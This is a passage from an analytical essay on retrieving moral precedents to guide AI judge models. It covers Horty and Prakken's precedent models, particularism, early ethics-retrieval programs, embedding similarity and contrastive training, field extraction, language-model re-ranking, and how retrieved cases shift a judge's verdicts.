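For case B, U = {competent person, a decision depends on the truth} and Con = {spares distress}. The father's message meets the condition on opposing factors, because sparing distress was already present in B. It fails the condition on U because, although the father is competent, no decision depends on whether the dog is alive, so B does not bind. A does not bind either, because the father can retain the truth and his competence is a new factor against the untruth. Nor does E, because nothing suggests that the father will be glad when he finds out. The judge may therefore choose either response without contradicting an earlier decision in this bank.

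Case B would bind the judge if it had rested only on the other possible reason, that competent adults are entitled to the truth from their families. U would then be {competent person}, the father's message would meet both conditions, and the judge would have to prefer Response 2.

Horty's reason model is the version of his theory that uses such stated reasons. In his result model, U contains every factor that favoured the outcome. Prakken illustrates the difference with a trade secrets case that the plaintiff won. The defendant had obtained the secret by deception, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. Under the result model, a later plaintiff needs both factors to rely on this case. Under the reason model, if the court rested its decision on the deception alone, deception is enough, provided that the later case has no new factor favouring the defendant.

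Prakken also shows how a program could apply the rule by listing the relevant differences between a past case and the new one. These are the members of U that the new case lacks and the opposing factors that only the new case has. If a bank contains no contradictions, its cases force an outcome exactly when at least one case with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new one.

Judging relevant similarity is quite different from measuring distance. In a case like B, the mother might also have asked her son never to hide her results from her. That added fact makes the case less like B on any measure that counts differences, but it strengthens the reason to follow B. Two cases can also be very similar without either binding the other. The father's message differs from B in only one relevant way, and that is enough to free the judge from following B.

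The rule gives no second-best answer in such a situation. The father's message has one relevant difference from B, that no decision depends on the truth, and two from A, the father's competence and his ability to retain the truth. B could be considered nearer because it has fewer differences, but this would treat every factor as equally important. Prakken proves that when two cases with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case, neither set of differences contains the other, so the rule can't rank one case as closer without a further judgment about the weight of the factors.

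Inconsistent decisions are a practical problem for a moral case bank that uses this rule. Under the reason model's formal definition, a single inconsistency in the bank makes every decision count as forced, so the definition becomes useless. A bank built from many people's ratings will almost certainly contain inconsistencies. Prakken shows that the check for relevant differences still works under the result model, but it may then find precedents that force opposite verdicts, and a person would have to resolve the conflict.

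Missing information also causes problems. If a description doesn't say whether the father is competent, a program might treat him as incompetent or treat his competence as unknown. Prakken reports Horty's suggestion that people decide for each factor whether its absence should count for the other side. For competence, it would be reckless to count absence that way, because most adults are competent and most descriptions will omit it.

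Many moral factors come in degrees. A patient may be lucid in the morning and confused by evening, and it is hard to say how lucid they must be before lucidity counts against lying to them. Prakken proposes a model in which people don't have to set this threshold and only state which direction of change favours which outcome, for instance that greater lucidity always counts more strongly against lying.

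A deeper objection to U itself is that judges' stated reasons can be vague, and later judges reinterpret them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the related point that precedents can support several rules equally well, so a judge must choose among them on grounds such as justice or policy. Case B is an example because it has two possible reasons.

Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts gradually build a shared ordering of reasons instead of creating and modifying rules. On this view, an open question is a normal stage in the process. If reviewers confirm a label for Response 2 because the father is competent, competence then ranks above sparing distress in the bank, and the question is no longer open for the next message of this kind. This seems right to me as an account of how a bank becomes more definite, but it doesn't ensure that the first choice was good.

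### Matching relations instead of objects

Factor lists leave out who did what to whom. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner bases her theory of analogy on such relations. In her best-known example, an atom is like the solar system because electrons revolve around a nucleus as planets revolve around the sun. People drop attributes, such as the sun being hot and yellow, and keep the relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as one thing causing another.

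In that form, the father's case is one where a child conceals a loss from a parent because knowing would distress the parent. The son in case B conceals an illness from his mother for the same reason. The dog's death corresponds to the diagnosis, although the two have nothing else in common. In case C, an owner conceals a loss from a company to keep a policy going. The dog matches perfectly, but the relation that explains the lie is different.

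Rissland and colleagues describe a similar legal program, GREBE, which stored the facts of each case as relations and compared their structure. A legal expert graded its analyses alongside those of law students without knowing which were which, and the program compared favourably. This is decent evidence that matching structure can support legal arguments, at least when people have prepared the facts in the right form.

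In the father's case, structure matching would retrieve both case A and case B, which the judge needs, but it would give little help in choosing between them. The two cases have almost the same structure. They differ in the patient's competence, which looks like an attribute of a person, and structure matching tends to discard attributes.

One could include competence in the comparison by rewriting it as a relation, for example that the person can make their own decisions about the matter being concealed. This is a legitimate fix, but whoever makes it already knows that competence matters. Structure matching therefore seems more useful for finding candidate cases than for deciding which of them apply.

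### Features that change sides

So far, each factor has favoured the same side wherever it appears. However, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if that person stole it from a library.

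Whether the person will soon learn the truth can count for or against a lie. In case E of the case bank, the lie is harmless partly because the person will soon learn the truth, since the lie is told to set up a surprise party. If the father will soon learn the truth, this could count against lying to him. He may discover during his illness that his child deceived him, and wonder what else he hasn't been told. If a list included "will soon learn the truth" as a single factor, that factor would count in the wrong direction in one of these cases.

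The table avoids this by using a narrower factor, that the person will soon learn the truth *and be glad*. A defender of factors can always respond by splitting a factor whose direction varies. A particularist will answer that the splitting never ends, because a further circumstance could reverse the narrower factor too. For example, the guest at the party may be glad only because he has misunderstood who paid for it.

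The particularist may be right in principle, but a case bank's usefulness depends only on how often factors reverse direction among the cases it will receive. Unlike HYPO, a language model can also read the full description of a case and detect that a factor has changed direction, unless the developer has told it to follow the list of factors mechanically.

Dancy thinks experience of past cases teaches people what sort of importance a feature can have, but doesn't determine its importance in a new case. For AI feedback, this supports treating precedents as advisory rather than binding. However, a judge that may decide any feature now counts the opposite way could depart from any precedent. A sensible compromise would let the judge depart from a precedent that meets Horty's conditions but require it to name the circumstance that changed a factor's direction. A reviewer could then check whether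 that circumstance is in the conversation.

### Programs that retrieved ethics cases

Researchers were building programs to compare moral cases long before language models existed. The one closest to the father's message was Truth-Teller, which took pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth and explained how they were alike and different. According to Rissland and colleagues, its explanations were comparable to those of undergraduates.

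SIROCCO, by Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, retrieved past cases, along with principles from professional codes of ethics, for a new problem in engineering ethics. McLaren and Ashley (2000) had studied hundreds of professional ethics opinions and noticed that the people deciding cases made abstract principles more definite over time by tying them to particular facts whenever they explained a decision. For example, a principle about public safety comes to mean the collection of situations in which an ethics board has applied it.

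*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) tested whether those ties help with retrieval. The full version of SIROCCO was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem than a version that did not use the ties. It also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. This is the most useful early evidence for a moral case bank, because it suggests that what experts said about a case helps to retrieve it, beyond the words in its description.

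The evidence from SIROCCO has limits. Professional engineers work under written codes, and their ethics boards explain their decisions in fairly regular ways, while conversations with an AI assistant are much more varied. SIROCCO's cases also had to be written in a restricted language. McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to help people describe cases consistently, and tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations in a description. Modern embeddings remove the need for a restricted language, but small changes in what a description includes may still alter which cases the search returns. Full-text search in 2003 was also a far weaker baseline than embedding search is now.

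MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, was designed to reach decisions as well as find cases. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) described it in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. It combined first-principles reasoning about the consequences of a choice with analogies to earlier cases. It represented values by their order of magnitude to model people's reluctance to trade something they hold sacred, such as a life, for ordinary benefits.

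Dehghani and colleagues found that MoralDM could reproduce results from psychological studies and that it performed better as it accumulated examples, which supports the idea of adding cases to the bank over time. But as in Chen and Zhang's tests, its answers were compared with what people had decided, so reproducing a common moral mistake would have counted as a success.

MoralDM compared each new problem with every case it had stored. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, pointed out that this is impractical with a large store of cases and implausible as a model of how people reason. They extended MoralDM with MAC/FAC, a model of how people are reminded of analogies. MAC/FAC first makes a quick, rough comparison that ignores how the facts fit together, then compares the new problem's structure with that of the few cases that remain. Blass and Forbus tested the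 extension in three conditions on moral scenarios that are easy to confuse with one another.

A modern case bank works in much the same order as this design, and in both, the careful comparison cannot recover a case that the rough search missed. How often embeddings miss relevant cases has to be measured.

### Whether the judge must already know the verdict

All these accounts may be circular. If two cases are relevantly similar when they deserve the same verdict, the judge must determine what verdict the father's message deserves before it can identify similar cases, and by then it no longer needs them. Goodman's luggage example raises a smaller version of this problem, because once we name the respect in which two bags are alike, calling them similar adds nothing.

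I think the best reply begins by separating two uses of "similar". For retrieval, a case is similar if it raises the same moral question. A and B raise the same question but have opposite verdicts, so finding them can't require knowing the verdict. SIROCCO was meant to do this kind of retrieval, finding principles and cases worth considering and leaving the evaluation to the user.

Deciding whether a precedent is similar enough to apply is partly a moral judgment, but the panel in case B already made much of that judgment when it decided which facts its verdict rested on. A judge applying Horty's rule checks whether those facts are present in the father's case and whether any new facts support the opposite verdict. The judge has to understand the conversation and may have to interpret the panel's reasons, but it doesn't need to have already chosen between the two responses.

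The circle then reappears at an earlier step, because whoever wrote the panel's reasons had to know which facts mattered. Goodman described a way to reason despite this kind of circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) credits him with the technique later called reflective equilibrium. He developed it for logic, where people test rules against the inferences they accept, and inferences against the rules, revising whichever they are more willing to give up.

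Reviewers of a case bank can work in the same way, starting with a rough list of factors and using it to retrieve cases. If the list returns cases that seem irrelevant, or leads to a verdict they can't accept, they change the list or reconsider an old decision. They could have added competence this way, after noticing that A and B looked alike but had opposite verdicts. The reasoning is circular because the list and the decisions support each other, but new cases keep arriving from outside and can conflict with them.

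However, cases will upset the list only if someone notices what it omits. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, they may reach a stable list that omits something important, and every retrieved case will seem to confirm it. It therefore helps to have reviewers who disagree, and to occasionally include cases that the search ranked low and a person picked at random.

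## How similarity is computed, and how well it tracks moral likeness

A search program retrieves past cases before reviewers can argue about which features matter. It compares only the cases' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them, and returns the k stored cases whose embeddings are most similar to the query case's. This method is called nearest-neighbour search.

### Cosine similarity

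The usual measure of likeness between two lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

The top of the fraction grows when both lists have large numbers in the same positions. Dividing by the two lengths makes the score depend only on direction. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

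Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first is higher the more a text talks about pets and deaths, and the second is higher the more it talks about keeping painful news from a sick person. (The numbers in a real embedding don't have such neat meanings.) If the father's message is (4, 3) and case D, the condolence card, is (7, 1), their similarity is (4 × 7 + 3 × 1) / (5 × 7.07) = 0.88. The table gives invented numbers for four of the five cases.

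| Case | Embedding | Similarity to the father's message | Similarity if the first number is divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dementia patient | (1, 7) | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| B: hidden diagnosis | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C: pet insurer | (8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| D: condolence card | (7, 1) | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When set to retrieve two cases, the program returns D and C. If it divides the first number in every list by four before comparing them, it returns A and B, which raise the right moral question. The order depends on the weights, as it did in Tversky's formula, but here nobody chose the weights, which come from the texts the developers used to train the embedding model. The judge still has to work out which verdict is right, because case A's tiny lead over B has no bearing on that.

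Comparing the query case with every stored case is exact but slow in a very large bank. Many programs therefore use approximate search, which indexes the embeddings beforehand and checks only the most promising part of the index. This occasionally misses a close case. A moral case bank with a few thousand entries could use exact search instead.

### What general-purpose embeddings pick up

Most developers use an off-the-shelf embedding model. According to *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such models learn mostly from pairs of paraphrases or from questions paired with passages that answer them. The paired texts tend to share words and topics, so training does little to make the model represent what a text implies or what attitude it takes.

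For *StoryAnalogy*, Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023) collected 24,388 pairs of very short stories, such as one about a virus invading cells and one about a burglar breaking into a house. Crowd workers gave each pair two separate ratings based on Gentner's theory of analogy: how similar the things in the stories were, and how similar the relations between those things were. The researchers also computed an analogy score, which is high when the relations match and the things do not.

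They then measured how closely the ranking of the pairs by cosine similarity matched their ranking by the ratings, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. An OpenAI embedding model of the time scored 37 for similar things, 27 for similar relations and 0.7 for analogy. People scored 65, 70 and 62.5 on the same three.

The analogy score of 0.7 makes the model look worse for a case bank than it is. The score is the rating for relations divided by one plus the rating for things, so it falls when a model rates two stories as being about the same things. But a precedent that shared both relations and things with a new case would be excellent. The score of 27 for relations is more relevant, and it is still poor.

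Embedding models have improved since then, partly because developers now build some of them from large language models. Sun and colleagues compared 14 models with a baseline that represents a text by the words it contains. They tested these on seven datasets in which the answer depends on something implied, and the table shows accuracy on four of them.

| What the embedding had to reveal | Word baseline (%) | Best embedding model (%) |
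|---|---|---|
| What a speaker implies | 56.5 | 80.3 |
| Political leaning of a news article | 41.6 | 71.5 |
| Implicit hate speech | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Social bias | 80.7 | 85.4 |

Sun and colleagues call the overall gains marginal. That is fair for the older models, which averaged 65–70% against the baseline's 62%, but somewhat harsh on the best ones, which reached 75%. A greater concern for a moral case bank is that the gains were smallest on the two of the seven datasets closest to moral judgment. Even the best model beat the baseline by only 7.5 points on implicit hate speech and 4.7 on social bias.

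Newer models may not fix every problem of this kind. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared similarities between measurements such as "2 kilometers", "2000 meters" and "2 meters". The similarities reflected the measurements' spelling more than their quantities, and the study found no systematic improvement in newer models. Quantities often matter morally. A person's age can determine whether they can consent, and a loss of $20 is different from one of $20,000, so relying on the embedding alone to capture such facts would be risky.

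*Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested embedding search on cases where similarity in wording conflicts with similarity in underlying structure. In mathematics, when a problem with the same structure was heavily disguised in different wording, the search never ranked it first, although it could be found further down the list. In a second test, on records of AI agents' actions, a correct match could not mention the same object or container as the query, and the search did worse than chance.

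Such tests are deliberately unfair to embeddings because they make the case with the most similar wording the wrong match. They show which signal prevails when the two conflict, but not how often that happens in a real case bank. Often it won't, because many cases about lying to sick relatives will mention lying, illness and relatives, and a general-purpose model will find those. The father's message is harder because its most distinctive words, about a dog, have little to do with what makes it difficult.

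### Training the embeddings on moral labels

One remedy is to retrain the embedding model to give moral likeness more weight. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) did this in *Morality is Non-Binary*, using about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled using Moral Foundations Theory. The theory divides morality into five pairs of virtues and vices, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating.

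The training method, contrastive learning, works on groups of three texts. For a tweet labelled "harm" and "betrayal", the program picks a second tweet with the same labels (the positive example) and a third with different ones (the negative example). The negative example has either the opposite labels, "care" and "loyalty", or labels from other foundations. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

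loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the first tweet and its positive example, and the sum runs over the positive example and the negative examples, which are all the texts the program contrasts it with. The setting τ determines how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.7 to the positive example and 0.8 to a single negative example gives a loss of 1.31. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss drops to 0.31.

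Park and colleagues report that the off-the-shelf model failed to produce meaningful moral similarities, though their figures show a weak signal. On a scale where 100 means identical, fairness tweets had an average similarity of 29.7 to one another, 23.7 to loyalty tweets and 17.5 to cheating tweets. After training with labels, these averages were 77.9, 28.8 and 34.6. These figures come from the training tweets, but held-out tweets showed the same pattern. Further training on the tweets without their labels did not help, so the improvement came from the labels.

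However, labels do not guarantee that the model learns moral likeness. The trained model placed "care" and "purity" tweets unusually close together. The researchers looked for a reason and found the word "god" in both groups, particularly in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Shared vocabulary in the training data still seems to have influenced which tweets the model treated as similar.

The choice of label matters even more for a case bank. A model trained on verdicts would learn to put case B, the hidden diagnosis, near case C, the insurance lie, because both were wrong. It would also push B away from case A, although a judge needs to compare A and B. The positive example for a moral case should therefore raise the same moral question, whatever its verdict.

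Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, extended this approach to pictures and captions. Their model's training compares two sets of moral labels, M₁ and M₂, by their overlap:

moral similarity = 2 × |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁ ∪ M₂| − 1

Identical sets score 1, sets with nothing in common score −1, and {care} compared with {care, loyalty} scores 0. The training penalises the model when its similarities differ from these scores. It also keeps an ordinary objective that matches pictures to their captions.

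Condez and colleagues then used each test item as a query and counted another item as relevant if it shared at least one moral label. They measured average precision, which is high when relevant items come early in the results. Fine-tuning with the labels in the objective raised average precision from 38.7% to 61.8% for text and from 42.1% to 71.7% for images. Fine-tuning on the same material without the labels in the objective raised it to at most 46.3% for text.

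In one example, the original model was given a photograph of a handshake and returned other black-and-white photographs. The retrained model's results included a person with a dog, people working together and two people in conversation, which all fit themes of care or respect. These pictures are closer in moral theme, but none of them would help anyone decide whether a particular handshake was wrong. Five broad foundations are too coarse for finding precedents, since Cases A, B and D would probably all count as "care", as would most of what a kind assistant writes.

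The labels are also unreliable. When Condez and colleagues had people label 200 images, agreement was 0.42 for care and only 0.18 for fairness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on disputed labels will learn a compromise between them.

Developers could train on their own written rules instead of broad moral foundations. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen et al., 2026) represents each safety rule as a small set of directions in the embedding space. It embeds a request and its response together as a unit vector z, and scores it against a rule as ‖Uᵀz‖², where the columns of U are the rule's directions. The score is 1 if z is a combination of those directions and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. One response can score highly on several rules.

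Bei and colleagues use these scores to detect and rewrite unsafe responses, not to find past cases. But a case bank could store the scores for every case and retrieve cases that involve the same rules to a similar degree. This method would resemble SIROCCO, an older system that used the links ethics boards had drawn between principles and facts. This method would miss any moral question the rule set does not mention.

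### Extracting fields before embedding

Retraining the embedding model requires thousands of labelled examples. An alternative is to change the text it receives. A language model first reads the case and writes down the parts that matter, and the program embeds those.

The most detailed evidence for this comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation system that retrieves past posts and classifies the new one by a vote over their risk labels. They tested it mainly on posts that set men and women against each other, where hostility often takes the form of sarcasm or sweeping claims. Twenty moderators labelled 50,000 posts, and the system could retrieve 40,000 of them as cases.

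An extraction model called NoteCap reads each post, including text in its images and speech in its videos, and fills in five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence spans | Six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments, copied word for word |
| Core claim | A statement of the post's main point, in about 150–200 words |
| Topic | For example, marriage and family |
| Subtopic | For example, domestic violence |
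| Expression type | For example, a complaint |

The program joins the fields into one text and embeds it. The text includes copied fragments because a summary can omit the words that determine how serious a post is, while the full post obscures them with irrelevant details.

The examples in the table come from a post about an argument in a car. The poster writes that a man slapped her and made her nose bleed, and she asks whether all men are like this. A summary might well leave out that question, which is important for this kind of moderation because it turns a complaint about one man into a possible claim about men in general.

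Lu and colleagues tested the fields on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, changing only the text that the program embedded. They calculated precision and recall separately for each label.

| Text embedded | Precision, safe (%) | Recall, safe (%) | Precision, unsafe (%) | Recall, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full post | 66.0 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| Summary | 73.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Extracted fields | 85.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 85.2 |

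Searching with full posts was not much better than guessing, which would give about 50%. Summaries helped, and extracted fields helped considerably more. The same happened on a public dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, where precision on safe prompts rose from 61.0% with full text to 68.2% with summaries and 85.4% with extracted fields.

The fields may not account for the whole improvement, because Lu and colleagues had also trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts annotated with exactly these fields. In another test, they gave general-purpose models the same extraction task. Precision on safe posts was 80.0% when GPT-6.1-sol filled in the fields, compared with 85.3% for NoteCap. That test used different posts, so its results are only roughly comparable with those for summaries, but they suggest that a good general-purpose model with the right list of fields could achieve perhaps half of the gain.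 This is encouraging for developers who can't annotate 100,000 moral cases.

The second test also checked whether extraction is repeatable. Each model described the same 5,000 posts five times, and Lu and colleagues counted a post as unstable if any later run produced a different set of top five cases than the first run did.

| Extraction model | Safe posts with a changed top five (%) | Unsafe posts with a changed top five (%) |
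|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| NoteCap | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is a strict measure, since one replaced case in one run is enough to count as a change. The changes had little effect on overall accuracy, because the system consults 16 cases for each post and replacing one rarely changes the outcome. With GPT-6.1-sol, precision on safe posts typically varied by about a third of a percentage point between runs.

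A moral case bank would have less protection. It may hold only two or three cases on a given question, and a single detail can decide which of them applies. If one run describes the father as "ill but mentally competent" and the next only as "ill", the search may favour B the first time and A the second. Developers could run the extraction several times and send a case to a person if the descriptions differ on anything important. Repeatability alone doesn't show that a method works well, though. In the first test, embedding the full post was perfectly repeatable but gave the worst results.

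### Which fields a moral case would need

Xiaohongshu's fields suit content moderation better than moral judgement. Expression type helps to distinguish a sarcastic attack from a personal complaint, but it would be of little use in deciding whether to lie to a sick parent. Selecting "suspicious" fragments makes sense for a moderator looking for violations, but a moral judge also needs the facts that favour an action.

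The fields could also be modelled on those used to describe stories. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) breaks short narratives down into characters, relationships, actions, goals, location and a proverb that expresses the message. Relationships, actions and goals would work well for moral cases, and location would seldom matter. Including the proverb would be harmful, because an entry such as "honesty is the best policy" would put a verdict in the description of the case.

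A reasonable first list for moral judgments of AI responses might look like this, filled in for the father's message and three of the invented cases.

| Field | Father's message | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Child to parent | Comforter to patient | Son to mother | Customer to insurer |
| Act | States that a dead dog is well | States or implies that a dead spouse is alive | Hides a diagnosis | States that a dead dog is alive |
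| Aim | Spare distress | Spare distress | Spare distress | Money |
| Consent | Unknown | Unable to give it | Unknown | No |
| Vulnerability | Ill, competent | Dementia | Dying, competent | None |
| Who bears the harm | The father | The patient, if anyone | The mother | The insurer |

Compared row by row, the father's message matches B closely and C only in the act. The dog now takes up only a few words in one of the six fields, so the embedding of this text should be closer to A and B than the raw conversation's embedding would be.

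The consent field needs an "unknown" value, because most users won't mention consent and a language model told to fill in every field may invent an answer. Role matters because some roles carry special duties. A doctor who hides a diagnosis breaks a professional obligation that a son doesn't have. Recording who bears the harm separates cases where someone risks their own welfare from cases where they risk someone else's.

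Joining the fields into one text, as Lu and colleagues do, leaves the embedding model to decide how much each of them counts. A developer could instead embed each field separately and add up the results with chosen weights:

similarity = w₁ × cos(role, role′) + w₂ × cos(act, act′) + w₃ × cos(aim, aim′) + …

This makes the weights visible, so reviewers can question them. *StructSim* (2026) takes this further for design ideas. GPT-5.5 turns each idea into a graph of connected concepts, and an embedding model represents the concepts, so a comparison can account for how the parts fit together.

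Any list of fields will reflect its writers' view of what matters, and people may find it hard to agree on one. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which of two stories was more like a third, and whether the course of action, the outcome or the theme had contributed significantly to their decision. Agreement was 0.33 on the choice of story and between 0.05 and 0.11 on the aspects, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the aspects was low partly because annotators ticked "theme" almost every time. Even so, people can apparently recognise that two stories are alike more reliably than they can explain why. It would be wise to derive the fields from many comparisons between actual cases as well as from experts' opinions about what is important.

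### Having a language model re-rank the candidates

Even with good fields, an embedding model processes each case separately, so anything it leaves out of the embedding is unavailable when the program compares two cases. A language model can read the query case and a candidate together and look for how they correspond. Doing this for the whole bank would be slow and expensive, so the search would have two stages, as in MAC/FAC. Cosine similarity would pick, say, 50 candidates, and the language model would rank them.

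In 2023 this would not have helped much with disguised cases. Cheng and colleagues gave language models a story and four possible analogies: the right one, a decoy with similar nouns, and two random ones. GPT-3.5 chose the decoy 56% of the time and the right answer 37%, while people chose correctly 86% of the time. Sourati and colleagues found the same weakness with longer narratives. When the matching story shared a message with the original but little else, GPT-4 scored below chance unless it received worked examples or other guidance.

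Language models have since become much better at this. In 2026, Hatzel and colleagues organised a task that compared the two approaches on plot summaries from Wikipedia. In one half, systems could read all three stories before choosing which of two was more similar to the third. In the other, they had to embed each story without knowing which others it would be compared with. Hatzel and colleagues defined similarity by the pattern of events, outcomes and themes, and told annotators to disregard names and settings.

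| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 56.25 |
| Older general-purpose embedding model (e5) | 66.75 |
| Best embedding system | 72.00 |
| Best system that compared the stories directly | 78.00 |

The most accurate method that compared stories directly used a language model that voted several times and, when its votes were split, compared the stories aspect by aspect. It was right about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single human annotator would do about as well.

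The six-point gap between the best systems may not be typical. The organisers kept only stories on which two language models had disagreed, which made the task harder for language models. They had also used an older embedding model to pick stories that were difficult to tell apart, which made it harder for embeddings. But Hatzel and colleagues note that direct comparison beats separate embedding in almost all retrieval tasks, so there is little doubt about the direction of the result.

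The best embedding system also used extraction, embedding only a description of the course of action that had been written beforehand. The runner-up used the same embedding model with a statistical correction to its numbers and got three fewer of the 400 answers right. Extraction therefore seems to have mattered less here than at Xiaohongshu, perhaps because plot summaries leave out most of the noise found in social media posts.

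Re-ranking helps only if it sorts the results by the right feature. *Retrieved but not ranked* also tried re-ranking results by the words they shared with the query, which worsened them in mathematics and improved them for the agents' records. The study suggests using this as a quick check. If re-ranking by shared words worsens a moral case bank's results, then similar wording is a poor guide to similar moral questions in that bank, and more resource-intensive methods are probably worth using.

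The instructions given to a language model also affect how well it identifies analogies. In Cheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 answered 34% of the questions correctly when the prompt only asked for the best analogy, and 44% when it explained what an analogy was. A re-ranker for moral cases should receive a similarly specific question, such as which of these cases depends on the same moral issue. It should not be given the stored decisions, so that it can't favour cases for their verdicts.

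The first search still limits what a re-ranker can achieve. Suppose the right precedent is among the first 50 candidates for 90% of query cases, and the re-ranker ranks it high enough to reach the judge in 80% of those. The judge then receives it in 72% of all query cases, and a perfect re-ranker could raise that only to 90%.

None of these studies measured the first of those shares for moral judgments of AI responses. A developer could measure it by having people read part of the case bank, without using the search program, and mark every case that raises the same question as one in a sample of new cases. The first search can fetch 100 candidates instead of 50 with little extra computation.

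## How retrieved cases are turned into a label

A good search gives the judge perhaps ten or fifteen past cases, but the system still has to turn them into a label. The developer can paste the cases into the judge's prompt as advice. Alternatively, the judge can check whether each case applies, and a binding vote of those that do decides the label. The developer can also count the decisions of the nearest cases without using a language model.

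### Cases as advice in the prompt

In the advisory design, a program retrieves the k nearest cases and puts their facts and decisions into the prompt, along with the rule set and the query case. The judge outputs a label after a single pass over the prompt. It may follow a past case, distinguish it from the query case or ignore it, and its output doesn't have to show which. Class-RAG, Meta's moderation system, uses this design, with a classifier trained for the task as the judge.

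Past cases can heavily influence a decision even when they are only advisory. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the study of approval decisions mentioned earlier, gave models a set of written rules, a request and three past cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play. The rules guaranteed refunds only under two hours and left other requests to discretion. The three past cases were near-copies of the request. When their recorded decisions were denials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries. When the researchers changed only those decisions, from denials to approvals, it approved the refund in all six.

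Across 65 such close calls under nine sets of rules, the same change raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower when it was given past cases that deserved approval than when it was given ones that deserved denial. One explanation is that a borderline request looks weak beside requests that clearly qualify. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so real weaknesses in the requests do not fully explain it.

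The verdict in Case A, about comforting a dementia patient, would pull the judge of the father's message towards Response 1, the untruth. But the facts of Case A might push the judge towards Response 2, because lying to a competent father seems harder to justify than lying to a patient who cannot retain the truth. That contrast is a sound reason here, but a developer could not rely on such contrasts being sound in other cases.

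Recorded decisions had much less effect when the past cases were less similar. In another run, Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with variants of a different request under the same rules, and the effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0. Moral precedents will often be less similar too, as when a case about a dog's death is retrieved for one about a terminal diagnosis. With the same advisory prompt, precedents might therefore have little effect in most cases and a large effect in a few.

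Written rules only partly protect against mislabelled cases. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify political texts using written definitions and the most similar labelled examples. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" on the examples without changing the definitions. Of the reports that Llama-3.3-70B had put in either category, 79% moved to the other. In a similar test on sentences from party manifestos, only 9% moved. A developer who wants the rules to override the cases should test whether the model follows the rules when the two conflict.

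### An applicability check and a binding vote

Chen and Zhang's case law grounding limits the judge's discretion to one question, whether a past case applies. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model ranks the stored cases by cosine similarity to the new case, and the program keeps the nearest 15.
2. A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent or as not applying. The language model sees one past case at a time, in a fresh prompt.
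3. The program adopts the most common decision among the precedents. In a tie, it picks the tied decision that has the precedent closest to the new case. If there are no precedents, it treats all the retrieved cases as tied, so the nearest one determines the outcome.

The second step is the difficult one, and Chen and Zhang's prompt for it was fairly loose. They told the model that a past decision is relevant if the new item shows "some similarities" to it. Under that test, case C, the lie to the pet insurer, would count as relevant. A prompt for moral cases should have the model check whether the facts that justified the past decision are present in the new case.

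Their prompt also showed the past decision. A model that already leans towards one outcome could then accept the cases that support that outcome and reject the rest, so the vote would only repeat its initial judgment. Hiding the decisions until the check is complete would prevent this, but any reasons attached to a case would need careful editing because they usually reveal the decision.

This kind of vote binds the judging program more tightly than precedent binds many courts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes a judicial opinion that calls adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". Some courts can overrule a bad decision, but the program can't, so people have to correct the case bank.

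### How case law grounding compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang released their study as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2025. They tested two tasks: deciding whether moderators should keep or remove a Reddit comment, and rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The 95 participants were 35 Reddit users from three communities and 60 crowd workers in two groups. All the crowd workers had seen toxic posts online, but only one group had also been the target of them.

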